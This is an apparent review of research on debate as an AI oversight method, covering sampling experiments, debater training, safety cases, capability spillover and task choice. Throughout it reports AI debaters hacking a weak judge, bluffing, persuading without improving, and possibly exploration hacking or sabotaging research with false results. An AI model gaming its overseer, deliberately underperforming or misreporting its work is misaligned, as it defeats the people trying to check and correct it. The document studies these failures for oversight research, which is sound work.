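(r / N)ⁿ − ((r − 1) / N)ⁿ

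The first term is the chance that no draw ranks above the item. The second is the chance that every draw ranks below it, which means the item itself was never drawn. When n is 1, all items are equally likely and there is no optimisation. As n grows, the probability concentrates on the top item. For the critic, the ranking is reversed.

Because the formula applies to existing samples, the researchers can increase the pressure on the proposer, the critic or both without calling the debater again. With real training, they would need a separate run for each combination.

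The initial sampling takes about 52,500 calls to the debater and costs around $500 per question, plus about $3 for the judge. The group's main set of 28 questions would therefore cost about $14,000 for one debater model. Each additional round multiplies the cost. For example, adding 20 replies to every rebuttal would take another million calls per question.

### A small tree worked by hand

A tree with two solutions and two critiques of each is enough to show how the method works. The numbers below are invented. Solution A is correct, and solution B is wrong but looks convincing.

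| Solution | Score with no critique | Score after critique 1 | Score after critique 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| B (wrong) | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Without a critic, picking a solution at random gives an accuracy of 50% and an average score of 0.7. Best-of-two selects the higher-scoring solution unless both draws are the other one, so it selects that solution with probability 1 − (1/2)², or 75%. The judge prefers B, the incorrect solution, so best-of-two produces a very small case of judge hacking, in which accuracy falls to 25% while the average score rises to 0.75.

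With an added critic that has no optimisation, each solution's value is the average of its scores after the two critiques. The averages are 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, because one of the critiques exposes B's flaw. A now ranks first, and best-of-two selects it 75% of the time.

Next, optimise the critic with best-of-two as well. The more damaging critique of each solution now has a weight of 75%:

- A: 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.55
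- B: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.7 = 0.25

Both values are lower, but A still ranks first and accuracy stays at 75%. A stronger critic improves accuracy only if it changes the order of the solutions.

An optimised critic can put the correct solution first when an ordinary critic would leave the wrong one ahead. Suppose the correct solution, A, scores 0.6 and 0.4 after the critiques, while B scores 0.9 and 0.2. B ranks first because its average is 0.55 and A's is 0.5. With an optimised critic, the averages fall to 0.45 for A and 0.375 for B, so A moves ahead and accuracy rises from 25% to 75%.

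A rebuttal round adds a layer at the bottom of the tree. If the proposer had two rebuttals to critique 2 of solution A, with scores of 0.5 and 0.9, best-of-two would give that critique a value of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8, which would replace the 0.5 in the table.

### What the sampling found

Arcadia Alignment drew its 28 questions from programming problems, grid puzzles and formal proofs that a computer can check. It chose questions that Sonnet 4.6 solved sometimes, but no more than 60% of the time, to leave room for improvement.

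With no critic, selecting the solutions the judge preferred raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on the grid puzzles, but on the programming problems, accuracy fell as the judge's scores rose. Adding a critic countered this hacking of the judge on programming and proofs. A rebuttal round raised accuracy further on programming and puzzles but lowered it on proofs.

Debate also gives the system more text to work with, so the researchers compared it with letting the proposer think for as long as the longest debate. Debate still helped more on programming and puzzles, but the extra thinking helped more on proofs.

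Optimising the critic by choosing among ten critiques made almost no difference to proposer accuracy compared with using ordinary ones, and the same was true of rebuttals. If this carried over to training, teams could train the proposer against a fixed critic and avoid producing a model trained to find flaws, a skill that is useful well beyond debate.

However, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. When the proposer chooses from only a few solutions, even a perfect critic can't raise accuracy by much. A weakly optimised critic rarely changes the order of the solutions, while a strongly optimised one depends on a handful of critiques and gives noisy results. Arcadia Alignment describes the question as unresolved and suggests critic optimisation might matter on harder problems, or once the proposer has learned to exploit the ordinary critic.

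Results on individual questions support this. On five of the ten programming problems, a stronger critic helped because it was better at finding an input on which the solution fails. On another problem, a stronger critic hurt because even the best critiques contained no such input.

One of the group's examples also shows that a winning critique can be unsound. The proposer had guessed a formula for the average number of steps a random walk takes to visit every point in a network. An ordinary critique tested the formula on a starting point with two neighbours, wrongly confirmed its answer of 6, and left the judge's score at 0.59. The strongest critique put the answer for the same network at 4, and the score fell to 0. The formula is wrong, but the correct answer is 5, because the walk takes one step to reach the first neighbour and an average of four more to reach the other. The critic won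 with a bad calculation because it happened to support the right verdict, and both selection and training would reward it for that.

### What sampling misses

Arcadia Alignment claims that a debate format can work in training only if it shows positive results under sampling, although positive results don't guarantee that it will. The first half of this claim is too strong, because a format could fail under sampling and still work after a long training run. Training can build up behaviour that 50 samples would almost certainly miss, including honest behaviour such as a new way of checking a proof.

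The sampling tree also treats every question separately. If a certain confident phrase swayed the judge on any topic, a debater trained with rewards for using it in a programming debate would become more likely to use it in a debate about a proof. In the sampling tree, the phrase matters only on questions where the model happens to produce it. The group acknowledges this gap, which is serious because a trick that works on every topic is the kind of judge hacking that oversight researchers most need to know about.

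Best-of-N also applies less optimisation pressure than training. The group cites Gao and colleagues, who found that plotting accuracy against the score being optimised gives similar curves for best-of-N and reinforcement learning, though reinforcement learning goes further along the curve. A trend seen with best-of-N may therefore have the same direction under training, even if its size differs. This is less clear when two players are improving against each other.

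The group also made compromises to keep costs down. The debaters could not reason privately, so critics often listed several mistaken objections before reaching a real one, which made the judge less likely to accept anything they wrote. The judge had to answer in a single word, whereas a judge in a real training run would probably reason first. When the researchers let it reason on the programming problems, the results barely changed, except that accuracy without a critic improved.

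Sampling is better at finding problems than at ruling them out. If ten samples are enough to exploit a judge, a long training run against that judge will probably exploit it too, but a judge that withstands ten samples may still fail during training.

### Whether these methods have spillover of their own

An inference-only experiment can still get better answers out of a model. Arcadia Alignment reports that selecting from ten samples raised accuracy by 20–40%.

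That gain matters little on the tasks in the experiment, because a developer can pick out correct solutions with program tests or a proof checker instead of spending $500 on debate. Best-of-N is also an old technique that capabilities researchers know well.

The gain would matter more on tasks with no such check. A follow-up comment under the group's post reports that averaging the judge's score over many ordinary critiques had a large effect, while selecting the most damaging critiques had very little, except on programming problems with rebuttals. The commenter estimates that this kind of scoring has an advantage of about 20 percentage points, and finds this surprising because other work had shown that a simple majority vote does as well as more elaborate methods. This was a quick analysis of a few questions. If the result holds up, developers could use the scoring to get better answers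 from existing models, which prompted multi-agent debate has mostly failed to provide, and could train new models on the answers it selects.

The shorter format in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* raises a similar issue, because a company could adopt it as it stands. Producing a reward for RLAIF from one answer, one critique and one verdict takes little compute, and the study is explicitly about improving such rewards.

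Experiments that compare debate formats also make later training more efficient. Arcadia Alignment hopes to learn which formats work best in which domains, so that teams can avoid wasting training runs. This would help both oversight researchers and anyone else who wants to train models through debate. The group expects AI companies to train against methods like debate whether or not it does this work. If so, its work mainly affects how well they do it, though it may also make a better method available sooner.

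Researchers can reduce this kind of spillover by not trying to improve the proposer. Carro and colleagues assigned the debaters their positions and measured only whether the judges changed their minds, so their experiments contain no method for producing better answers. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal also focused on the verdict, although a better verdict can still be used as a better reward in training. Applying best-of-N to the proposer is worth the added risk mainly when the study is meant to predict the effects of training.

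## Training debaters when the question requires it

Researchers need to train debaters to find out whether a model that learns to win debates also gives more accurate answers, and whether the judge still reaches sound verdicts after the debaters have had tens of thousands of debates to learn what it rewards. Inference-only experiments can give only suggestive evidence on either question.

Kenton and colleagues' 2026 experiments show how far training can move a debater from its prompted behaviour. In some runs, they told the critic to confirm correct solutions and object only to errors that changed the answer. In others, they told it to give the strongest evidence it could against the proposer. Early in training the critic often conceded, but by the end it rarely did under either prompt, because it received more reward when the judge ruled against the proposer. Prompting the critic to be honest,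 without training it, would not have revealed this change.

The team also told some proposers to give wrong answers. These proposers started out much less accurate, but they learned to ignore the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as the others. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test, and they leave for later work the case where a model has learned to misbehave instead of being prompted to.

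### What a safety case needs from training

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Buhl and colleagues, all at the UK AI Security Institute, sketched one for an AI research agent that might sabotage its developer's work, for example by reporting false results. The argument rests on four claims:

1. Training has brought the agent close to an equilibrium of the debate game, where neither debater could do much better by changing its strategy.
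2. At that equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in only a small fraction of cases.
3. Further training during deployment keeps the fraction small.
4. In this setting, a small number of errors can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

Prompted debates can't establish claims 1 and 3, which are about the results of training. They can help support claim 2, part of which is that human judges make few systematic errors. Buhl and colleagues suggest trial debates as evidence for that part, and a study could run these without training debaters. Claim 4 depends mostly on precautions such as keeping the agent in an offline datacentre.

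Training alone doesn't establish claim 1 either. If rewards level off, the debaters may have settled into a local equilibrium, where small changes don't help but a very different strategy would. A capable model might also engage in exploration hacking, deliberately avoiding some winning arguments so that training doesn't reinforce them. Buhl and colleagues therefore want evidence that the model isn't passing up large rewards. One of their ideas is to hold the proposer fixed and continue training the critic. They would count it as evidence against exploration hacking if the proposer's reward barely fell. Another is to use best-of-N on a trusted model to estimate how much reward further exploration should bring, which gives inference-only work a supporting role.

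They don't yet know how to obtain robust evidence of this kind, and they don't think anyone could currently make a strong safety case from their sketch. Debaters may also keep getting slightly better at winning for as long as training continues, which would leave no obvious point at which to say the debaters have reached equilibrium.

### Early experiments with assigned answers

The first teams to train language models for debate used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages such as short stories. The debaters could read the whole passage, but the judge could see only the parts the debaters quoted. The researchers assigned each debater an answer to defend.

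In experiments reported in 2023, Anthropic used reinforcement learning to train debaters based on Claude 2, and trained the judge at the same time by showing it the correct answers. On 500 new questions, the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% after 50 training steps. A judge trained on the same questions without the arguments stayed at about 67%. These figures average over debaters of different strengths, so the improvement came from training the judge. Stronger debaters didn't clearly lead to more accurate verdicts.

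*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found that training the debaters made the judge slightly more accurate. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, then kept it fixed while they trained the debater, a small open model called Llama 3 8B. At each turn, the debater wrote two alternative speeches and the researchers played out the rest of the debate from each. They then trained the debater to favor the speech that left the judge more confident in the debater's side. The judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with debaters that had only learned to imitate transcripts. Training consultants in the same way did not improve accuracy like this.

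Trained debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as they had at the start, which probably helped the judge. Their replies to each other seem to have mattered much less. Judges were right 77% of the time after a debate, 75% after reading two consultants who had argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's work, and 68% after reading a single consultant. Most of debate's advantage over a single consultant therefore came from hearing both sides.

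Neither experiment could show whether debate training makes a model's own answers more accurate, because the debaters never chose an answer. Assigning the answers also limits one kind of spillover, since the training rewards a model for defending wrong answers as well as right ones. The training can still make the model more persuasive. Arnesen and colleagues think it may be feasible to train much more persuasive debaters by using larger models and more compute.

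### How accuracy can rise while the judge gets worse

Wells and colleagues let the proposer choose its own answer. They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mid-sized open model, on the harder problems in MATH, a set of competition questions, with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. For comparison, they also trained the same model without a critic and, separately, with RLVR. Proposer accuracy rose in every case. With the weak judge, debate did better than training without a critic but worse than RLVR. When the Qwen model was the judge, the methods performed about equally well, probably because that judge could already tell right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly.

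Meanwhile, the critic learned to exploit the judge. In the longer version of the debate, where the critic spoke last, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate after about 50 steps. The critic forcefully condemned proposals whether or not they were wrong, and the judge increasingly rejected correct ones.

It may seem odd that the proposer kept improving against a judge like this. The explanation is probably that training compares answers to the same question with each other. Suppose the proposer writes eight answers, half of them correct. These numbers are invented:

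- Early in training, the judge approves 90% of correct answers and 50% of wrong ones. The average reward is 0.7, so correct answers score 0.2 above average and wrong ones 0.2 below. The judge's accuracy is 70%.
- Later, the critic has persuaded the judge to reject almost everything. It approves 10% of correct answers and 2% of wrong ones. The average reward is 0.06, so correct answers score 0.04 above average and wrong ones 0.04 below. The judge's accuracy is 54%.

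The judge is now barely better than chance, but it still slightly favours correct answers, so training pushes the proposer towards them. The push is weaker, and it would disappear if the critic became equally good at discrediting right and wrong answers.

Wells and colleagues present the experiment as an illustration. Their published curves come from a single random seed, and they put more work into the debate prompts than into the prompts for the condition without a critic. They also limited how long the models could reason, a choice Kenton and colleagues criticise. Even so, the result shows that a debate experiment can have capability spillover without demonstrating reliable oversight.

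### What the 45% means for spillover

Kenton and colleagues' own experiment, published in August 2026, used a stronger model and harder problems. On problems held back from training, RLAIF peaked at 72.6%, compared with 74.7% for debate and 77.3% for RLVR. They treat RLVR as an approximate ceiling and calculate how much of the distance between RLAIF and that ceiling debate covers:

(debate − RLAIF) / (RLVR − RLAIF) = (74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45

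Debate therefore recovered about 45% of the gap, but that is only 2.1 percentage points. The 45% is uncertain because the RLVR figure comes from a single training run. If the true RLVR peak were at the bottom of its 95% interval, about 75.9%, then 2.1 points would be about two-thirds of the gap.

For estimating spillover, the result depends on what the debate-trained model is compared with.

| Comparison | Accuracy | Difference with debate, in points |
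|---|---|---|
| The same model before this training | Slightly under 66.7% | About +8 |
| RLAIF | 72.6% | +2.1 |
| RLVR | 77.3% | −2.6 |

The method scored 2.6 points below RLVR, which supports the earlier estimate that publishing it gives developers almost nothing new for mathematics. However, the trained weights score about 8 points higher than the model the team started with, which would matter if that model were at the frontier.

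Many tasks are only partly checkable. In a summary of the work, Kenton and colleagues point out that a coding agent should write maintainable code as well as code that passes tests. A program can check whether code passes tests but not whether it is maintainable, so a debate method might be useful to developers even where RLVR already works well.

For tasks with no answer key, RLAIF is the relevant comparison, and 2.1 points probably understates the advantage. The researchers found each method's peak by checking accuracy against known answers, which a developer working on such tasks wouldn't have.

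### Whether the judge holds up

With RLAIF, the judge's approval kept rising while the proposer's accuracy fell. The proposer had learned to present solutions more persuasively without making them better, and the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With debate, the judge's verdicts remained reliable for much longer and the proposer's accuracy stayed near its peak.

Although this seems to contradict Wells and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues saw the same problem when they did not limit the length of critiques. The critiques grew much longer, the judge tended to favour long critiques, and the critic soon won almost every debate. Limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words prevented this. Kenton and colleagues think the critic would probably hack the judge without some such restriction. However, 150 words may not be enough to explain a subtle error.

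They also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. A single critique then protected the judge less well, but adding a rebuttal brought accuracy almost back to the level of debate with the normal judge. The arguments didn't improve. The critic often bluffed, and the proposer responded with more aggressive language. An extra round can therefore make the verdicts more useful for training even when neither debater is arguing honestly.

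To find out whether the debaters were still learning, the team matched each version of the proposer against slightly earlier and slightly later versions of the critic. The critic seemed to stop improving about a quarter of the way through training, and the proposer at about 40%. This is the sort of evidence that claim 1 of the safety case needs, but it can't rule out a much better strategy that neither debater found.

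### When the debaters don't learn

Buhl and colleagues based their safety case on prover-estimator debate, a newer format meant to deal with obfuscated arguments. These arguments contain a flaw that neither side can find with a realistic amount of work, and in ordinary debate, a critic who can't point to the flaw loses. In prover-estimator debate, a prover breaks its claim into smaller claims and an estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a claim where it thinks the estimate is wrong, and they repeat the process until they reach something simple enough to check.

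Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, an AAAI summer symposium paper, tried to train models to do this on QuALITY. They began with a version of Llama with only 1 billion parameters and later tried versions with 3 billion and 8 billion. Larger commercial models checked the final claims. The estimator learned from these checks at every iteration, while the prover received a reinforcement learning update every fifth iteration.

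Training had little effect. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly below zero. A measure of how far the prover had moved from the original model remained almost flat, so Guan and Hou suggest that an untrained prover would have behaved much the same. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the smaller claims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support.

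Guan and Hou conclude that a game can reward honesty at equilibrium without giving models a practical way to learn to play it. This is a reasonable worry about claim 1, but their experiment is weak evidence for it. They argue that the failure is structural and not just a matter of scale, yet they list small models, short debates and noisy rewards among the likely causes. The prover would have had only about 20 updates in 100 iterations. Guan and Hou also say that agents learned to exploit the estimator, which is difficult to reconcile with a prover that hardly changed.

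The models learned almost nothing in this experiment, so its capability spillover must be close to zero. For the same reason, the experiment can't show whether honest or dishonest provers would win once they had learned to play.

### Whether the critic needs training

With a fixed critic, a team wouldn't have to train a model to find flaws, but the evidence conflicts on whether a fixed critic is good enough. In preliminary experiments, Kenton and colleagues used existing models as fixed critics and did no better than RLAIF. They concluded that training the critic alongside the proposer was essential. Arcadia Alignment, which imitated training with nested best-of-N, found almost no benefit from optimising the critic, though it considers the question unresolved. Wells and colleagues didn't test a fixed critic.

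One likely reason for the difference is the length of the contest. A proposer has little chance to discover what a fixed critic overlooks when choosing among ten solutions, but many chances during a long training run. Related methods offer some support for this. *RLAC* (Wu et al., 2026) trains a generator to write text or code while a critic tries to name a specific test that the output will fail. Critics that kept learning worked better than fixed ones. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) describes a system for training AI agents that keeps the critic's feedback current as the agent changes, and reports more stable training.

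However, in *RLAC*, an external validator checks whether the output fails the test, so the critic can't win by bluffing the way a debate critic can. The case for training the critic is therefore stronger when something other than the judge can confirm its objections.

The two debate experiments also differ in how many critiques they use per solution. Arcadia Alignment scored each solution by averaging the judge's verdicts over a large pool of ordinary critiques. In Kenton and colleagues' main training method, each sampled solution receives a single critique, so one poor critique can distort its reward. An ordinary critic might look better in Arcadia Alignment's sampling experiment because averaging removes much of the noise.

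Training the critic may also help the proposer directly. Kenton and colleagues use one set of weights for both roles, so a model that practises attacking solutions may learn to avoid the same mistakes when it writes its own. They note that the two roles could instead interfere with each other. If practice as a critic does help, some of the apparent improvement in oversight comes from the model becoming more capable.

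Another experiment by the same team suggests that convincing the judge may be harder for a critic to learn than finding flaws. They held the solutions fixed and used the answer key to train the critic in two ways. It learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the right verdict. Making a critic better at spotting errors could therefore add a useful capability without helping the judge much.

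A direct test would train the same proposer against each of three critics: a frozen copy of the starting model, a copy that the researchers update occasionally, and a critic that trains throughout with its own weights. Until someone runs this test, a team concerned about spillover could begin with the frozen copy and train the critic only if the judge's verdicts start to get worse.

### Ways to limit a training run

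Most debate training so far has been limited in some way, but researchers usually give reasons other than spillover. Guan and Hou used small models for efficiency. Arnesen and colleagues trained a small set of added weights to save memory. Kenton and colleagues used a weaker, frozen judge to imitate a company supervising a new model with an older one. The same limits can reduce spillover, but each one also prevents the experiment from showing something.

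Training a small open model produces weights that few people would want. But the model may also be unable to play the game, as in Guan and Hou's experiment, so a failure could be due to either the model or the debate format. Weak models can also exaggerate problems. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* revisits an experiment from an earlier study, which had reported that RLHF taught models to mislead people. About 86–88% of the examples in that experiment had been cut so short that the model couldn't have worked out the answer. Replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and making some minor fixes eliminated the reward hacking. The experiment didn't involve debate, but a debater that can't learn to be right has the same incentive to learn to be persuasive instead.

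Running fewer training steps reduces capability spillover less than it might seem. In Kenton and colleagues' main debate runs, accuracy levelled off around 40% of the way through. Stopping there would have kept most of the capability gain and lost most of the evidence on whether the judge stays reliable. In Wells and colleagues' experiment, a 50-step run would have ended just before the judge's verdicts collapsed. A very short run does limit the gain, but it provides little more evidence than best-of-N would about how the judge performs under sustained pressure.

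Freezing the judge keeps the study from producing a better judge, which developers could use as a source of rewards. But the debaters then train against a judge that never changes, so the experiment can't show whether retraining the judge would stop them from exploiting it. Anthropic's judge improved with training, and a developer using debate would probably update its judge from time to time. Using several different judges might help without training any of them, but *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* notes that few experiments have tried this.

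Limiting the training data may be the most promising option. Kenton and colleagues repeated some of their runs with a random 20% of the problems. With RLAIF or RLVR, models trained on the smaller set were less accurate on new problems than models trained on the full set, so they gained less general mathematical ability. The smaller set had less effect on how well models learned to convince the judge. The researchers suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be similar across many questions, while mathematical skills are more specific to each one. If so, a small dataset would reduce the capability gain and still reveal judge hacking.

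This rests on one experiment, and the published comparison covers RLAIF and RLVR, not debate. A random sample of mathematics problems also differs from a dataset on a single narrow subject. Training only on geometry, for instance, would limit what the model learns, but it wouldn't show whether a judge that can evaluate arguments about geometry can also evaluate arguments about research.

For testing the judge under sustained pressure, the evidence favours a complete run on a small dataset over a short run on a large one. The model should be able to solve some of the problems before training and to write critiques relevant to the solution. Otherwise the run may only repeat Guan and Hou's result.

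### What training costs

Training debaters is sometimes cheaper than avoiding training. Wells and colleagues estimate that each training step of 512 debates cost about $2.50, so a 100-step run cost about $250, or half a cent per debate. Arcadia Alignment's sampling method cost about $500 per question, so its main set of 28 questions cost about as much as 56 of these training runs.

Most of the cost difference comes from the models. Arcadia Alignment paid for a commercial model close to the frontier, while Wells and colleagues used an open model with short responses. Training also needs a separate run for each setting, so testing four settings three times each would bring Wells and colleagues' total to about $3,000. They estimate that a larger or newer model could multiply the cost by ten.

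Training debaters can also require a lot of hardware. Guan and Hou's run with an 8-billion-parameter model took four days and 200 gigabytes of graphics memory to complete 120 iterations. Debate also takes longer to train than RLAIF. Kenton and colleagues had to use a quarter of the learning rate to keep training stable with two players, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions.

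A team with a few thousand dollars can therefore train debaters on an open model, which may cost less than sampling from a frontier model. The low cost also makes it easier for others, including people who only want the more accurate proposer, to repeat a published method.

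## Choosing tasks and models that are weak or artificial

The choice of task determines how useful a debater's new skills are outside the experiment. Developers want models that are better at mathematics but have no use for a program that is better at choosing pixels, so artificial tasks have the least spillover. But they also leave out more of what makes real work hard to oversee, so it is harder to know which of their results apply elsewhere.

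Irving and colleagues used pictures in 2018 for a practical reason: language models were not yet good enough to hold a debate.

### Image games

Their experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. Two debaters see an image that is hidden from the judge. Each claims it shows a particular digit, then they take turns revealing one pixel at a time, up to four or six pixels in total. They can't lie about a pixel, but a dishonest debater can choose misleading ones. The judge, a small neural network, picks whichever of the two claimed digits better fits the revealed pixels.

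AI systems in 2018 were weaker than people at most tasks, so Irving and colleagues couldn't use debaters that were smarter than the judge. Instead, they gave the debaters extra information, the hidden picture, as a substitute for greater ability.

The judge recognised 59.4% of digits from six randomly chosen pixels and 48.2% from four. In debates between an honest player and a liar who had to commit to a false digit in advance, the honest player won 88.9% of the time with six pixels and 85.2% with four. When the liar could win with any wrong digit, these rates fell to 74.4% and 59.7%.

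The experiment did essentially nothing to advance AI capabilities. The debaters were search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before each move, and the only trained model was the judge, whose design came from a software tutorial. The result shows that honesty has an advantage when both sides play very well against a fixed judge, but it can't show that a model would learn to play that well or that the advantage holds when debaters can use language.

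Some of the findings come from the rules of the game. Most successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues think this is because debaters could reveal only pixels that contained ink. The easiest way to show that a digit isn't an 8 is to point to a blank space where an 8 would have a line, and the rules didn't allow that.

The 2018 experiment compared debate with random pixels but not with consultancy. A 2026 follow-up added the comparison with consultancy, using digits, pictures of clothing and small colour photographs. The researchers also made a version of each collection without the simple statistical differences between classes. They divided every image into 36 cells and let the judge see four, which gives 58,905 possible selections. A consultant named a class and revealed the four cells that best supported it. In the two-turn debate, a proposer named a class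 and revealed two cells, then a critic revealed two more to make the judge doubt the proposer's answer.

The follow-up also varied how hard the players tried to win, using a method called quantilization. A quantilizer ranks its options and picks one at random from the top fraction. Suppose one selection in 1,000 would fool the judge, and the consultant ranks those selections highest. The chance of fooling the judge depends on the fraction:

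| Consultant picks at random from | Chance of fooling the judge |
|---|---|
| All selections | 0.1% |
| The top 10% | 1% |
| The top 1% | 10% |
| The top 0.1% | 100% |

Picking from the top fraction q can make an option at most 1/q times as likely as under a random choice. Researchers can therefore set the optimisation pressure precisely, much as they do by choosing N in best-of-N.

The main experiments used a judge trained on random cells and then kept fixed. The table below shows how often the answer was correct on four of the six collections. The first two columns involve no debaters, and the last two show proposer accuracy when the players always choose their best move.

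| Images | Judge, one random selection | Judge, averaged over all selections | Consultancy | Two-turn debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 60.6% | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| Digits, altered | 58.0% | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.0% |
| Clothing, altered | 55.6% | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.3% |
| Photographs | 39.3% | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% |

As optimisation increased, consultancy became less accurate on all six collections, by between 3.1 and 22.8 percentage points, while debate stayed roughly level. This is weaker evidence for debate than it looks, because even at the best setting, debate was less than 3 points more accurate than averaging the fixed judge's opinion over every selection, which requires no debaters. The researchers concluded that the critic mainly kept the proposer away from rare, misleading selections and did little to help the judge reach answers beyond its own ability.

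They then trained judges on the games themselves, using the true labels, so that the judges could learn how players select evidence. With these judges, debate no longer had an advantage. On digits, when the judge could see the players' claims, consultancy reached 94.4% and the best version of debate reached 94.1%.

Irving and colleagues deliberately kept their judge fixed, because training it alongside the debaters requires knowing the truth, which real overseers often don't. The follow-up's researchers agree that a trained judge is unrealistic but recommend using one anyway, because the theory behind debate assumes a judge limited only by computing power, with no biases to exploit. An image game takes little enough compute to run with both a fixed and a trained judge. If debate helps only the fixed judge, it is probably compensating for that judge's weaknesses.

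The follow-up also tested a rule that made the critic name a class of its own before revealing any cells. The critic often chose the same class as the proposer, which left neither player with any reason to reveal useful cells, and the accuracy of judges who couldn't see the claims fell to about 58%. Having the critic name its class at the end fixed the problem.

These experiments also had almost no spillover, since the players were exact search procedures with nothing to train. But image games are limited in what they can show about debate in general, because random parts of a picture usually point towards the right answer, while random lines from a book rarely answer a question about it. The players also couldn't make arguments, and letting them attach a single yes-or-no signal to each cell barely changed accuracy. The researchers suggest that arguments may matter most when the judge has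 the evidence but lacks the computing power to work out what it means.

### A counting game

Even simpler games can help researchers decide whether a task is too hard or too easy for their models. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) used a simplified version of Nim in which two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running count, and the first to reach 21 wins. Language models wrote programs that played the game against each other.

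Whoever goes first can always win by bringing the count to 1, then adding enough after each of the opponent's moves that the two moves total five. This brings the count to 6, 11, 16 and finally 21. Once a program contains this rule, a smarter model can't improve its play.

The researchers expected skill at the game to depend on general ability in three stages. Below some level of ability g₁, a model can't play properly and small improvements make no difference. Above a higher level g₂, it plays perfectly and further improvements make no difference either. In between, skill rises in a straight line:

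skill = E₁ + α(g − g₁)

In this formula, g is the model's general ability, E₁ is its skill on the lower plateau and α is how much skill rises with each extra point of ability. Ability and skill are both measured in Elo, the chess rating system, in which a player rated 400 points below an opponent has about a 9% chance of winning. The programs' results broadly matched this pattern, with some deviations among the weaker models.

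The counting game isn't a debate and has no judge, so it provides no direct evidence about oversight. Its spillover is negligible because the best strategy is already known. But a team designing a debate experiment can use the same idea by testing a proposed task on several models of different strengths. If the stronger models do no better, the task is probably on one of the plateaus, and training on it is unlikely to show much.

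Engels and colleagues also applied the model to debates in which the judge couldn't read the source article. The judge's skill rose with general ability on three sets of questions but stayed mostly flat on a fourth. They estimated that oversight through debate would succeed 51.7% of the time across a 400-point gap in general ability, but acknowledged that a judge who guesses is right 50% of the time. A close fit in a counting game therefore doesn't guarantee a useful prediction about debate.

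### Stories that the judge can't read

Reading tasks add language and arguments but still rely on hidden information. In the usual design, the debaters can read a QuALITY story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and the judge can't. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael describes this as a form of sandwiching, which tests oversight without superhuman AI by checking whether a non-expert with AI assistance can match an expert. Here the non-expert is the judge, and the expert is someone who has read the story. If debate closes the gap between them, it might also help experts oversee systems more capable than themselves.

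The debaters can support their arguments with certified quotes, which the judge knows are real. The pixels served the same purpose in the digit game. Irving and colleagues argue that debate depends on some evidence of this kind, since two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if nobody reveals the coin.

Capability spillover from reading tasks is small but not always zero. Current models can already read a whole story of this length, so practice at finding passages in it adds little. The main exception is persuasiveness, which a debater trained to win may carry over to other subjects.

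The design can show whether a judge can reach the truth from passages that two opponents have selected. It is less informative about tasks where the judge has all the evidence and still can't tell who is right. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* points out that debate's advantage in earlier reading experiments shrank when the judge could see the passage. So some of the benefit came from finding evidence rather than checking arguments. Michael also warns that the positive results came from a single domain, and notes that a DeepMind study had found no benefit on closed-book tests such as GPQA and MMLU, whose questions have no accompanying text.

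Wells and colleagues avoided hidden information because they think it is unlike the way companies will use debate. They are probably right about short mathematical proofs, but some supervision involves material too long for the overseer to read. Kenton and colleagues mention summaries of long documents and records of what a coding agent did. Results from hidden-passage experiments are more relevant to these tasks, if the judge can verify the quotes.

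Detective stories let researchers control the facts available to debaters. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), two models accuse different suspects using the same set of facts, which they can interpret but not add to. Each story has a known solution. The researchers test whether changes in the arguments can push the verdict towards a chosen side. This lets them study how a judge responds to presentation without giving one debater more knowledge than the other. The task uses few skills that a developer would want to improve, though a reliable way to sway judges could help someone make a more persuasive model.

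### Competition mathematics and code

In mathematics and coding tasks, the judge can see both the problem and the proposed solution but may not be able to tell whether the solution is correct. These tasks come closer to the case where a debater thinks better than its judge. They also have more spillover, because developers want models that can solve them.

Arcadia Alignment chose tasks with checkable answers because it thinks debate training that fails on these will almost certainly fail on tasks with no clear answer. This is a sensible reason to start with them, but the inference may not always hold. Kenton and colleagues point out that their judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, even if it found a mistake in the reasoning. A flawed argument can still end in the right answer, so the judge might have to solve the problem itself. On a task where the judge assesses the reasoning,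 pointing out one serious mistake could be enough to settle the debate. Debate could therefore do worse on some mathematics problems than on tasks with no clear answer.

The task also has to leave room for improvement, or the experiment may be unable to distinguish one method from another. When proposer accuracy is the main result, that same room allows a capability gain, so a team can't rule out a gain and still be able to show that debate works.

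Good datasets are difficult to find. *When does debate help a weak judge?* describes several that a team abandoned. The models already scored as high on ZebraLogic, ARC AGI, Knights and Knaves, and HumanEval+ as the accuracy of the labels allowed. If 5% of a dataset's labels are wrong, for example, a model that answers every question correctly will score only 95%. BigCodeBench, APPS and OMNI-Math had too many unreliable labels. Wrong labels are especially damaging in debate experiments, because a judge that correctly rejects a bad solution may appear to have made a mistake.

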